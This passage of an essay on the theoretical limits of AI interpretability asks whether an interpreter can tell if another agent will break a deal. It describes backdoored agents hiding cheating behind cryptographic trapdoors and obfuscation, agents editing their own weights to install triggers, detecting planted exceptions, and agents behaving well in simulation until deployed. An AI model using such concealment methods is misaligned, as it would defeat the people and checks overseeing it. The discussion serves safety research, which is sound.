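Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, and Gumbau Mezquita both argue from hardness results like these that no procedure for certifying an AI can be sound, complete and tractable (polynomial-time) if the AI has to behave well over an open-ended range of inputs. A procedure can have any two of these properties. For example, slow but exact solvers are sound and complete for bounded networks.

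Agarwal offers two supposedly independent arguments. The first uses a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to check simple numerical conditions on a ReLU network's output over a bounded range of inputs. A sound and complete checker therefore can't be fast on every network unless P equals NP. Agarwal applies this to every non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad, because "keeps the deal in this one situation" is non-trivial and can be checked with a single run. But the argument does cover "never cheats", as the formula network shows. The second argument applies Rice's theorem to architectures that can carry out any computation, though Agarwal accepts that deployed language models, with their limited memory and precision, fall under the NP-hardness result instead.

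The other argument is statistical. Agarwal assumes that for any finite list of inputs there are two AIs that behave identically on the list, but only one is aligned. A fast checker has time to test only finitely many inputs, so it can't tell the two apart. If it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one, which makes it incomplete. Agarwal illustrates this with a model that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a checker that tests no inputs in that range can't distinguish them.

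This works against a tester who sees only outputs, but an interpreter with full access can read θ in the model's code and compare it with 0.05. For the same reason, Agarwal is wrong to claim that the statistical barrier would remain for every checker even if P equalled NP. In that case, A would have a fast way to check a ReLU network's weights over any bounded range of inputs. The conclusion still holds for A if P and NP are different, because the NP-hardness argument is enough by itself.

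Agarwal also tested a fast method called interval bound propagation on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The method takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the values each neuron could produce. It is sound, meaning it never certifies anything false, but its bounds can be too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range of −1 to 1. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified this for areas covering up to 49% of the region, but not for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal counts these failures as incompleteness. However, the trained network was only 95% accurate, so it may really have output less than 0.5 in parts of the larger areas, in which case the method was right not to certify them.

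### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

All of these results concern the worst case, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce the hard networks. The success of SAT solvers is a good reason for optimism. SAT is also hard in the worst case, but after decades of improvement, solvers do reasonably well on many practical problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that circuit questions about a single input can be translated into SAT, so interpreters could use these solvers. The translation isn't available for questions that cover all inputs.

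They also proved that no fast method can solve the hard circuit problems correctly in all but a small number of cases. This result seems to concern typical cases, but it doesn't rule out a fast method that fails on 1% of networks, because 1% is too many to count as "small" here. Such a method could still be very useful to A.

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against real networks having some structure that makes them easy to interpret. They cite experiments in which different search methods found different circuits, or circuits that failed outside the original tests. This seems fairly weak evidence to me, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Still, optimists can't yet name a structure that would make trained networks easy to interpret, so they can't tell A which networks it can trust the fast methods on.

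The optimistic case also depends on B having been trained in the ordinary way. Suppose B's maker picks two secret 300-digit primes and publishes their product. B contains a small network that multiplies any two 300-digit numbers it receives, and B cheats if the result equals the published product. Long multiplication of numbers this size takes a few million logical steps, so the extra neurons would add little to a network with billions of weights. The maker can make B cheat by entering the two primes, but A would have to factor the 600-digit product to find them.

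This trick relies on the difficulty of factoring large products of this kind, which cryptographers believe is hard for ordinary computers in nearly every case they generate. NP-hardness wouldn't be enough, because it guarantees only that some cases are hard. Obfuscation takes the idea further by trying to hide the workings of a whole program. Training is very unlikely to produce a trapdoor like this by accident, but an AI able to edit its own weights could install one. A can refuse to deal with any network that contains a suspicious multiplier, provided it recognises the multiplier.

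### Circuits that come with a proof

Researchers have begun to get guarantees for small trained networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searches for circuits using a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about every input in a region. The method joins the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. The verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of some given images. The search starts with the whole network and goes through its parts in order, removing each part if the verifier can prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance without it.

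They compared this with the usual approach, which tests the circuit only on sample images. They used small image classifiers that are standard in research on verification, and found 100 circuits for each dataset with each approach:

| Images | Time per circuit, samples only | Share that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, with proof | Share that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
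| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 100% |

The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, averaging 7 to 30 parts compared with 6 to 29. A part was a single neuron for the digits and a filter (a group of neurons that looks for the same pattern all over the image) for the other three. In a further test, Hadad and colleagues let the discarded parts take any values they could have for images in the region, instead of fixing them at zero. A circuit for the everyday objects then took 90 minutes.

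Discarding parts one at a time doesn't always lead to a small circuit. A network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) + x just outputs x for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search stops at once, even though removing the first two together would leave the output the same. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a matching circuit always still matches after parts are added to it, and they give conditions that ensure this. To get close to the smallest possible circuit, they also use a solver for another NP-complete problem, which often works well in practice.

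These networks are much smaller than frontier models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect their method to scale as verifiers improve. The search needs one proof for every part it considers. With a million parts and one minute per proof, it would take nearly two years, and each proof would probably take longer in a larger network. The halving method would need only about 20 proofs, but it gives the weaker kind of circuit, which may contain many idle neurons.

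Even with this guarantee, A would know only that the circuit imitates B near certain inputs, and would still have to work out from the circuit whether B cheats. A could instead use the verifier to prove directly that B keeps the deal in every situation close to a given one. For images, "close" means the pixels differ only slightly. But a situation in which the penalties for cheating have lapsed may not be close to any that A thought to check.

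## Is there any better way to understand an agent than to run it?

If A suspects that B would cheat once the penalties lapse, A can copy B into a simulation where the penalties have lapsed and watch what it does. This takes one run and requires no theory of how B works. Some people think A can't do better than this with a capable agent, because no shortcut exists, because any accurate account of the agent would be as long as the agent itself, or because programs can be written so that reading them doesn't help.

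### Systems without shortcuts

Wolfram's favourite examples of computational irreducibility are cellular automata. One kind is a long row of cells, each black or white, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise turns white. Starting from a single black cell, this produces an intricate pattern, but a little algebra gives a shortcut. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, exactly two cells are black, and each is that many cells from the starting cell. So we know the whole row after 1,048,576 steps without working out any of the earlier rows.

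Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, the successive colours of that cell look like coin flips. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether these colours can be found faster than by running the rule, so the irreducibility of even this standard example was then a conjecture.

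People who apply the idea to AI argue that a trained network is more like an ecosystem than a solar system. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between, but ecologists can't do this for a forest that a new species has invaded, because too much depends on how the parts interact. If capable agents are like the forest, studying B's weights is no substitute for running B in the environment where it will act. If A doesn't know that environment in advance, it can make only rough predictions from a rough model of B. Similarly, biologists know from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive to mate rather than a direct desire for descendants, but they still can't identify that drive from the genome alone.

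Some rigorous results support this. Panigrahy and Sharan's result about deadlines means that no interpreter can reliably predict every subject much faster than the subject acts. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that circuits made of randomly chosen reversible gates, which are small operations that can be undone, usually can't be shortened much. With high probability, a random circuit of L gates acting on n bits has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates, for L up to about 2ⁿ. If n is 100 and we ignore constant factors, replacing a circuit of 10²⁰ gates would take more than 10¹³ gates.

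But A doesn't need to know everything B will do. Under Rule 30, black can spread by only one cell per step, so any cell more than a million places from the start is still white after a million steps. A random reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, because each of its gates can be undone. You can predict that a chess program much stronger than you will win, even though you can't predict its moves. In the same way, A may be able to tell whether B will cheat without running B, even if running B is the only way to predict everything it will do.

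The argument also seems to imply that people can't predict one another, since human brains are presumably at least as irreducible as neural networks. Yet people do this fairly well from goals and habits. Defenders of the argument correctly reply that such predictions come from watching behaviour, and that neuroscientists who start from neurons have had much less success. But neuroscientists have only noisy recordings of a small fraction of a brain, whereas A can record every activation in B exactly, change one of them, and run B again from the same point. The slow progress of neuroscience is therefore only weak evidence about what A could do.

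The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that the outcome depends on the world as well as on B. Even if A understood B perfectly, it might not foresee a chain of events through which B's honest actions ruin A. But whether B now intends to keep the deal is a fact about B, and running B isn't a very good way to find out. Each run covers only one situation, and if B recognises that it is in a simulation, it can behave well until it is out.

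Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules completely describes the capabilities that make large language models (LLMs) valuable. Cheng reasons that such rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from human experts, and that expert systems were much weaker than language models are.

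This doesn't follow. The old expert systems were limited by what people could put into words and type in, so their weakness doesn't show that a much longer set of rules would be weak too. A model's code and weights are a finite list of exact instructions, and they are exactly as capable as the model. At most, the argument applies to rules short enough for people to read. Cheng adds that using a larger system to explain a language model leads to an infinite regress, since someone would then have to explain the larger system. But A can understand B even if no one has explained A.

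### How long must a faithful explanation be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters but low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

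*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao's Complexity Gap theorem is that if g's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than f's by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, g's shortest program would also compute f, but f has no program that short.

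This limits A less than it may appear to, because the theorem compares g with the shortest program for f, which may be far shorter than the file that contains the AI. The shipment program from earlier calculates a gain and a penalty, but "always keep" describes its behaviour perfectly in two words. Nobody knows how far the behaviour of a large trained network could be compressed.

More importantly, the theorem is about reproducing all of B's behaviour, while A may care about only a simple fact, even if B is extremely complex. Suppose B answers every proposal with "keep" followed by a reference number, which it looks up in a table of a million random ten-digit numbers. The table contains about 33 million bits, so any program that behaves exactly as B does must be about that long or longer. But anyone who looks at the code can see that B never cheats.

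Rao also argues that for smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually with their inputs, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is true of an explanation that divides the inputs into a grid and lists a value for each box, since ten divisions for each of 100 inputs would make 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. But Rao means this lower bound to cover every smooth function and every kind of explanation, which can't be right. A function that returns its first input and ignores the others is smooth, and one line describes it however many inputs there are. Rao does accept that explanations of a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole.

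Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the AI performs. Leaving out a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length, their result is:

expected log-perplexity + expected length of explanation ≥ expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity

"Expected" means averaged over the situations the AI meets and the right answers to them. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of Q, its perplexity on that answer is 1/Q. The logarithm of the perplexity (base 2 for bits) is 0 when the AI is certain of the right answer and 10 when it gives that answer a probability of 1/1,024. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's probability for every possible output to any desired precision. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program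 that produces the answer when given the question.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who knows the AI's probabilities can give likelier answers shorter codes, using about log(1/Q) bits for an answer with probability Q. The explanation and the code together are enough to recover the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that produces it.

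For example, suppose there is only one question, and its right answer is a fixed string of a million bits that no program can compress. Here are three AIs that might try to answer it:

| AI | Log-perplexity | Shortest faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the whole string | 0 | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Knows the first half and guesses the rest by coin flips | 500,000 | about 500,000 bits |
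| Guesses every bit by coin flips | 1,000,000 | a single line |

The total is about a million each time. An AI that performs well here has to contain the string, and so does any complete explanation of that AI.

The result is different if the right answer is a fresh set of coin flips every time. The answer's average complexity is still about a million bits, but the best possible AI can only guess, so the AI's log-perplexity is also about a million. The inequality then allows a very short explanation, such as "flips a fair coin a million times". Suzuki and Wang point out that their bound requires long explanations only if the complexity of the answers exceeds their entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact odds.

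Short answers weaken the bound too. The complexity of an answer is never much more than its length, because a program can simply contain the answer and print it. If B outputs only "keep" or "cheat", we learn almost nothing from the inequality. A reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 15,600 bits, so apart from the constant, the bound never requires an explanation longer than about a page of text. A stronger result requires treating a long list of questions as a single input and all the answers as a single output. The explanation must then be long if the answers contain many arbitrary facts that the AI gets right. Suzuki and Wang think that real tasks such as conversation are complex enough for this to matter, partly because programs wrote so badly before large models existed. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and that nobody can calculate the complexity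 in practice.

They conclude that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable by humans. They note that a model's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation, but these are too long for a person to read. A fairly small model with seven billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take 14 years.

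A computer can load the same file in seconds. An interpreter with full access already has the long explanation, but finds it hard to work out from it whether B will cheat. The inequality doesn't show how hard that is, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program runs. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their study. They also recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, which is all A is asking for.

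### Programs written to be unreadable

Obfuscation would be a more serious problem for A, because it is meant to defeat readers who have the whole program and plenty of computing power. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program so that someone holding the new version could learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. If this were possible for all programs, B could obfuscate itself so that A would gain nothing by studying its code instead of running it.

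In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can rewrite every program so that its text reveals nothing more than running it does. Their proof is based on a program that contains a long random password and a long random secret, and has two modes. In the first mode, it receives a guess at the password and outputs the secret if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it receives the text of another program and runs that program in its first mode, with the correct password and a time limit. It outputs 1 if the result is the secret and 0 otherwise.

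Someone who can only run this program will see nothing but zeros, since they would have to guess the password or the secret to get anything else. They can't distinguish it from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has its text can put it into the second mode and feed it that text, and the output will be 1. This works however cleverly the program has been rewritten, because the new version must still respond to the password in the same way. (A circuit has inputs of fixed size and can't take in a full description of itself, so Barak and colleagues used encryption to get the same effect with circuits.)

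Barak and colleagues also showed that a "scaled-down" version of Rice's theorem is false if one-way functions exist. Rice's theorem itself concerns programs that may run forever. In the scaled-down version, which concerns finite circuits, any behavioural property that a fast algorithm can decide from a circuit's description can also be decided by a fast algorithm that only runs the circuit on various inputs. If that were true, the only useful thing to do with a circuit would be to run it. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. The result shows that reading a program can work better than running it, but not that it usually does, because the two-mode program is contrived.

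Barak and colleagues also introduced a weaker kind of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, to which their impossibility proof doesn't apply. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an indistinguishability obfuscator as a fast algorithm that rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from hardness assumptions that cryptographers have long studied.

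If we obfuscated either the shipment program that compares gains with penalties or a program that only outputs "keep", padded to the same size, no efficient interpreter could tell which of the two it was reading. (Both can be circuits because any real deal has some maximum shipment.) A could not find out whether B's original program ever considered cheating, even by reading every line of the obfuscated version. This is the clearest case so far of an internal property that reading can't recover.

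Indistinguishability obfuscation can't hide a fact that every equivalent program of the same size reveals, such as how the two-mode program responds to its own text. If at least one equivalent program of that size hides a fact, the obfuscated version hides it too, because obfuscating that program and obfuscating the original give indistinguishable results. In that sense, no other method that produces programs of that size could hide more.

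The two shipment programs behave identically, so A doesn't need to tell them apart if it already knows that both always keep the deal. But A often studies B's workings to predict B's behaviour, and obfuscation can hide the evidence it needs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are planted behaviours that no efficient inspector can find, even with full access.

Known constructions are still far too slow to apply to a large neural network. An obfuscated agent would also look nothing like an ordinary one, so A could refuse to deal with it. An honest B would therefore have a reason to remain readable.

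### Spotting an exception when it arrives

In research done at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, Christiano and colleagues ask whether a defender can recognise a planted exception at the moment it takes effect. This is easier than certifying the whole agent beforehand, because the defender has a particular input to examine. In the deal, A would watch B choose and step in if the choice looked like an exception to B's normal behaviour.

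They define the problem as a game about a class of functions with two possible outputs, such as "keep" and "cheat":

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
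4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or the second function and the trigger. The defender has the function's full description and must say which case it is.

A class is ε-defendable with a given confidence if the defender has a strategy that wins at least that often against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already had an exception at the trigger and remove that exception in the second function, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

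If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. Suppose every function in the class cheats when the penalty is below some threshold and keeps the deal otherwise. The VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class keeps the deal at a low penalty but cheats at a higher one. A function with a threshold of 10 can't be changed to cheat at 57 without also cheating at every penalty in between, so a rare exception is hard to add.

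In general, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an exception that affects one input in a billion, that chance is on the order of one in a million. To win, the defender collects examples of the function's behaviour on other inputs, uses them to predict what a normal function in the class would do on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual output. It repeats this with new examples and takes the majority result.

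That strategy may take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders that must run quickly. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, then the class is efficiently defendable. Some classes they construct are easy to defend but hard to learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficiently defendable. Against the best attackers, an efficient defender does essentially no better than chance, even when it has the circuit's full description and the right input.

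The result about decision trees is more encouraging for A. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender runs the tree once on the given input, counts the questions on the path to a leaf (an endpoint that gives the answer), and raises the alarm if there are too many.

To see why this works, suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves. Each leaf at least 30 questions deep receives at most one input in 2³⁰, so a random input reaches any leaf that deep less than one time in a million. If the original tree and the altered one both send the trigger to leaves less than 30 questions deep, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least one input in 2⁶⁰. So if the attacker has to make the exception rarer than that, one of the two leaves must be deep, almost certainly the one in the altered tree.

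The defender learns this from a single run only because it can see the route as well as the answer. With the answers alone, it would need many more runs. This is a small but clear case where reading an agent is better than merely running it. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether something similar is possible for shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input size. That case matters because one pass through a neural network with a fixed number of layers is roughly a shallow circuit.

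The attacker in this game needs a method that works for a random trigger, whereas B could choose when to cheat. The game also assumes an honest original to deviate from, but B may have been disposed to cheat from the beginning. If B cheats often, its cheating isn't an exception, and this kind of defence isn't designed to detect it.

### Regularities that need a reason

Others at the Alignment Research Center have asked whether unreadable structure can ever completely lack an explanation. In 2025 Eric Neyman set out their computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

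Suppose a reversible circuit turns 3n bits into another 3n bits, and we run it only on inputs that end in n zeros. When n is 20, there are about a trillion of these inputs. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each output has about a one in a million chance of also ending in 20 zeros, so about a million outputs should. It is extremely unlikely that none would, unless the circuit's construction prevented it.

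The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes such a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the surprising property, some string of manageable length makes the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no string does. The string acts as an explanation, but it needn't be a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property as long as they are rare among random ones.

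Disproving the conjecture outright would also show that P and NP are different. If P equaled NP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof that it has the property. That proof could serve as the advice, so the conjecture would be true.

If something similar holds for agents, then a B that keeps the deal in trillions of situations where a random network would often cheat must have a compact explanation for doing so. This would rule out the most pessimistic view, on which B might be honest for no reason that anyone could state. But the conjecture doesn't imply that A could find the explanation in a reasonable time. For an obfuscated program, the explanation might include the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, and A may have no way to recover either. The checker can also accept a circuit that lacks the property, so A couldn't treat its approval as proof.

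### Does training produce unreadable structure by accident?

Nobody has shown that ordinary training creates anything like an obfuscated program, and there is reason to expect that it doesn't. Training makes many small changes to the weights, in directions that improve the network's results on examples. A cryptographic lock does nothing useful until almost all of it is in place, so training has no gradient to follow towards one.

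Obfuscation results such as Christiano and colleagues' rely on pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. No efficient algorithm can therefore learn such a function from examples alone, so training can't either. Efficiently learnable classes are also efficiently defendable, but this doesn't show that A can defend against whatever training can learn. The theorem requires one algorithm that can learn every function in the class, whatever the distribution of inputs, and the fact that training found one network on one set of data doesn't establish that.

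A network can also be hard to read without being encrypted. Training mostly selects for good outputs, not tidy workings, so a single task may be spread over thousands of neurons, each of which may also take part in unrelated tasks. The theorems above don't establish whether this makes a network merely tedious for a capable interpreter to read or as hard as the worst cases, so that has to be tested empirically.

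If developers used an interpreter to penalise networks that plan to cheat, training might start to favour reasoning that is hard to interpret. A network can avoid the penalty either by not forming such plans or by forming them in a way that the interpreter misses, and training rewards both equally. The concealment needn't be cryptographically secure to cause trouble, since it only has to get past the interpreter that was used.

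## Would a more powerful interpreter succeed?

Suppose that A is much more capable than B, with faster hardware, better ideas or both. Faster hardware removes some of the obstacles described so far but barely affects others.

### Machines that answer halting questions

Overcoming undecidability would take a different kind of machine, not just a faster one. An oracle machine is a computer that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers, in a single step, whether any ordinary program halts. With a halting oracle, A could find out whether the two-line cheater or the agent looking for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture ever cheats. A could even cover every situation with one question. It would write a program that runs B in all possible situations, a few steps at a time, and halts if B ever outputs "cheat". Then it would ask the oracle whether that program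 halts.

A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem if B can consult it too. As Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but can't in general predict other machines with the same oracle. Turing's argument applies again, because if some oracle machine could always determine whether other oracle machines halt, someone could write one that checks whether it will itself halt and then does the opposite. A stronger oracle could determine whether these machines halt, but not whether machines that consult the stronger oracle do, and so on.

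No known physical process works as a halting oracle. A superintelligence running on computer chips is still an ordinary program, so it can't solve undecidable problems. Like a weaker interpreter, it has to rely on deadlines, limits on B's hardware and the option of answering "don't know".

### Subjects that do the opposite

A version of Turing's trick also works against interpreters with limited time, and here more power does help. A contrary subject works out what the interpreter will predict and then does the opposite. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a simple example. A predictor is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. For any predictor, a contrary program can run the predictor on its own output so far and then output the digit the predictor didn't guess. The predictor gets every digit wrong, although the contrary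 program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much, because the contrary program can estimate the predictor's odds and output the digit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does hardly better than a coin flip.

However, a contrary subject has to finish running the interpreter before it can act on the prediction. Suppose B must choose within an hour, and A's interpreter would take two hours to run on B's hardware. B will reach its deadline without knowing what A predicts, and will have to choose some other way. Meanwhile, A can run B's whole hour of computation on its faster hardware and see what B does. This no longer works if B's hardware is as fast as A's, because either B can run the interpreter in time and do the opposite, or the interpreter is too slow for A to use before the same deadline.

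The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, as long as the increase is large enough to allow for a simulation. The proof uses a contrary program that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for t steps, and outputs the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within t steps can compute the same thing, because when given its own text it would have to output the opposite of its own answer. But a computer with somewhat more than t steps can run the contrary program. For Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the longer time only has to grow faster than t log t, which is about 50 times t when t is 10¹⁵ and the logarithm is base 2.

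So A needs more computing power than B to be sure of predicting it in a given situation, but not vastly more. Panigrahy and Sharan's result about deadlines means that A can't always predict B in much fewer than the t steps B itself takes, but A can always do it by simulating B, which takes t steps plus the overhead.

If B can also watch A's computation, it doesn't need to run A's interpreter, because it can wait for A's verdict and then do the opposite. Extra computing power therefore protects A only if B has to commit to a choice before it can see the verdict.

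### What a million times more computing power buys

Simulating B in one situation is easy, but A wants to know how B would behave in all possible situations. Finding a situation in which B cheats is NP-hard in general, so A can't count on any method being much faster than trying every situation.

Suppose A can already try 10¹⁸ inputs, or about 2⁶⁰. With a million times more computing power, A could try about 2⁸⁰, enough to cover 20 more yes-or-no facts. That is a very small gain when the inputs are prompts to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A's original hardware could try every three-token prompt, and the improved hardware every four-token prompt. To try every 20-token prompt, A would need another factor of 10⁷⁶ in computing power. A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number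 of prompts, but that is still 10⁵⁰ steps.

B can also make the search harder for A, with almost no extra computation of its own, by using a trapdoor like the one built from two secret primes. If the trigger is a secret string of random bits, and B's code contains only a version scrambled by a secure one-way function, A has to guess the string. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so B can cancel out A's millionfold advantage by adding 20 bits, about three characters of text.

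Extra computing power helps an interpreter a great deal against a subject that tries to out-compute it, but very little against one that hides its cheating among an enormous number of inputs.

### Does a powerful interpreter have to be complicated?

Legg's contrary program also limits how simple a good interpreter can be. Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, its contrary program would also be shorter than n bits, and the predictor could never learn that program's output.

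The seven-billion-weight model from earlier takes up 56 billion bits. An interpreter that could learn the output of every possible program of that length would have to be about as long. But a long program isn't necessarily confusing, so more capable AIs may not be harder to read. An encyclopedia contains far more than anyone can remember, but it is organised so that readers can find a single fact quickly.

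A short predictor can also make up for its simplicity with computing power. Legg describes one that learns any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those that have reproduced the digits so far, and uses one of them to guess the next digit. After 50 digits this takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. The method is hopeless in practice, but it shows that the interpreter needs to be long only if its subjects may take an extremely long time to compute their answers, which a subject with a deadline can't do. A is also in a much better position than Legg's predictor, since it has B's code and doesn't have to guess it from B's output.

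Legg also shows that beyond some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000, nobody can use a consistent set of rules to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits, even though some predictors do. Again, this applies to subjects with unlimited time. Legg's short predictor provably learns the sequences that are quick enough to compute.

### When neither is stronger

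Matching Pennies shows why equals have trouble predicting each other even if nobody sets out to be contrary. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the first player will choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that, it will also choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that it will choose heads. The same reasoning rules out tails. Running each other's code doesn't help, because it leads to the endless nesting of simulations described earlier.

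The deal between A and B is different because a contrary subject would do badly in it. If A expects B to cheat, A will cheat too. A contrary B would then keep the deal and get −1, instead of the 0 it would get by cheating. The danger to A is a B that cheats when A trusts it, like the subject G from earlier. A loses nothing by refusing G.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a limit on mutual prediction that doesn't depend on computers. He defines an inference device as anything that can reach a yes-or-no answer to a question about the world, whether by observing, predicting, remembering or controlling. No device can correctly answer every question, because it can't be right about whether its own answer will be "no".

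Suppose someone asks B, "Will A answer yes?" and asks A, "Will B answer no?" If B correctly answers "yes", then A answers "yes", which is correct only if B answers "no". If B correctly answers "no", then A answers "no", which is correct only if B doesn't answer "no". So A and B can't both be right. Two devices therefore can't both infer each other, provided that the choice of question for one never restricts the choice of question for the other. This holds even in a small, finite universe, and even if both devices can do things no computer can. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others. A committee of specialised predictors, with an overseer to choose the right one for each question, has the same limit because it counts as one device. Earlier, Wolpert had shown in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device",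 his counterpart of a universal computer.

These are limits on being right about every question, but A and B each need to be right about only one. A asks whether B will keep the deal, and B asks whether A will. If each keeps the deal exactly when its answer is "yes", they will both be right if they both answer "yes", and also if they both answer "no". The contradiction appears only when one tries to match the other while the other tries to differ. Wolpert's theorem therefore doesn't stop two equals from correctly predicting that both will cooperate.

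### Understanding yourself

An agent reading its equal faces a problem similar to that of an agent reading itself. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) examines what an agent can prove about software S that tries to tell whether programs halt, but may answer wrongly or not at all. Charlesworth shows that if the agent can prove, for every program, whether S gets it wrong and what S's answer is if there is one, then the agent can find a program on which it does better than S.

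That program, called CheckMate, runs S on CheckMate's own text. If S answers "halts", CheckMate loops forever, and if S answers "doesn't halt", CheckMate halts. So any answer S gives is wrong, and the agent knows the opposite is true because it can prove what S answers. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. The agent can prove that S doesn't give a wrong answer, so it can conclude that CheckMate never halts.

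If S were the agent itself, the agent would have to do better than itself, which is impossible. So no agent can prove all these things about itself, or about an exact copy of itself. The argument requires the agent to be right only about S. The agent can be wrong about everything else, and S can be wrong nearly all the time. Many attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's theorems to minds instead require the mind to be infallible.

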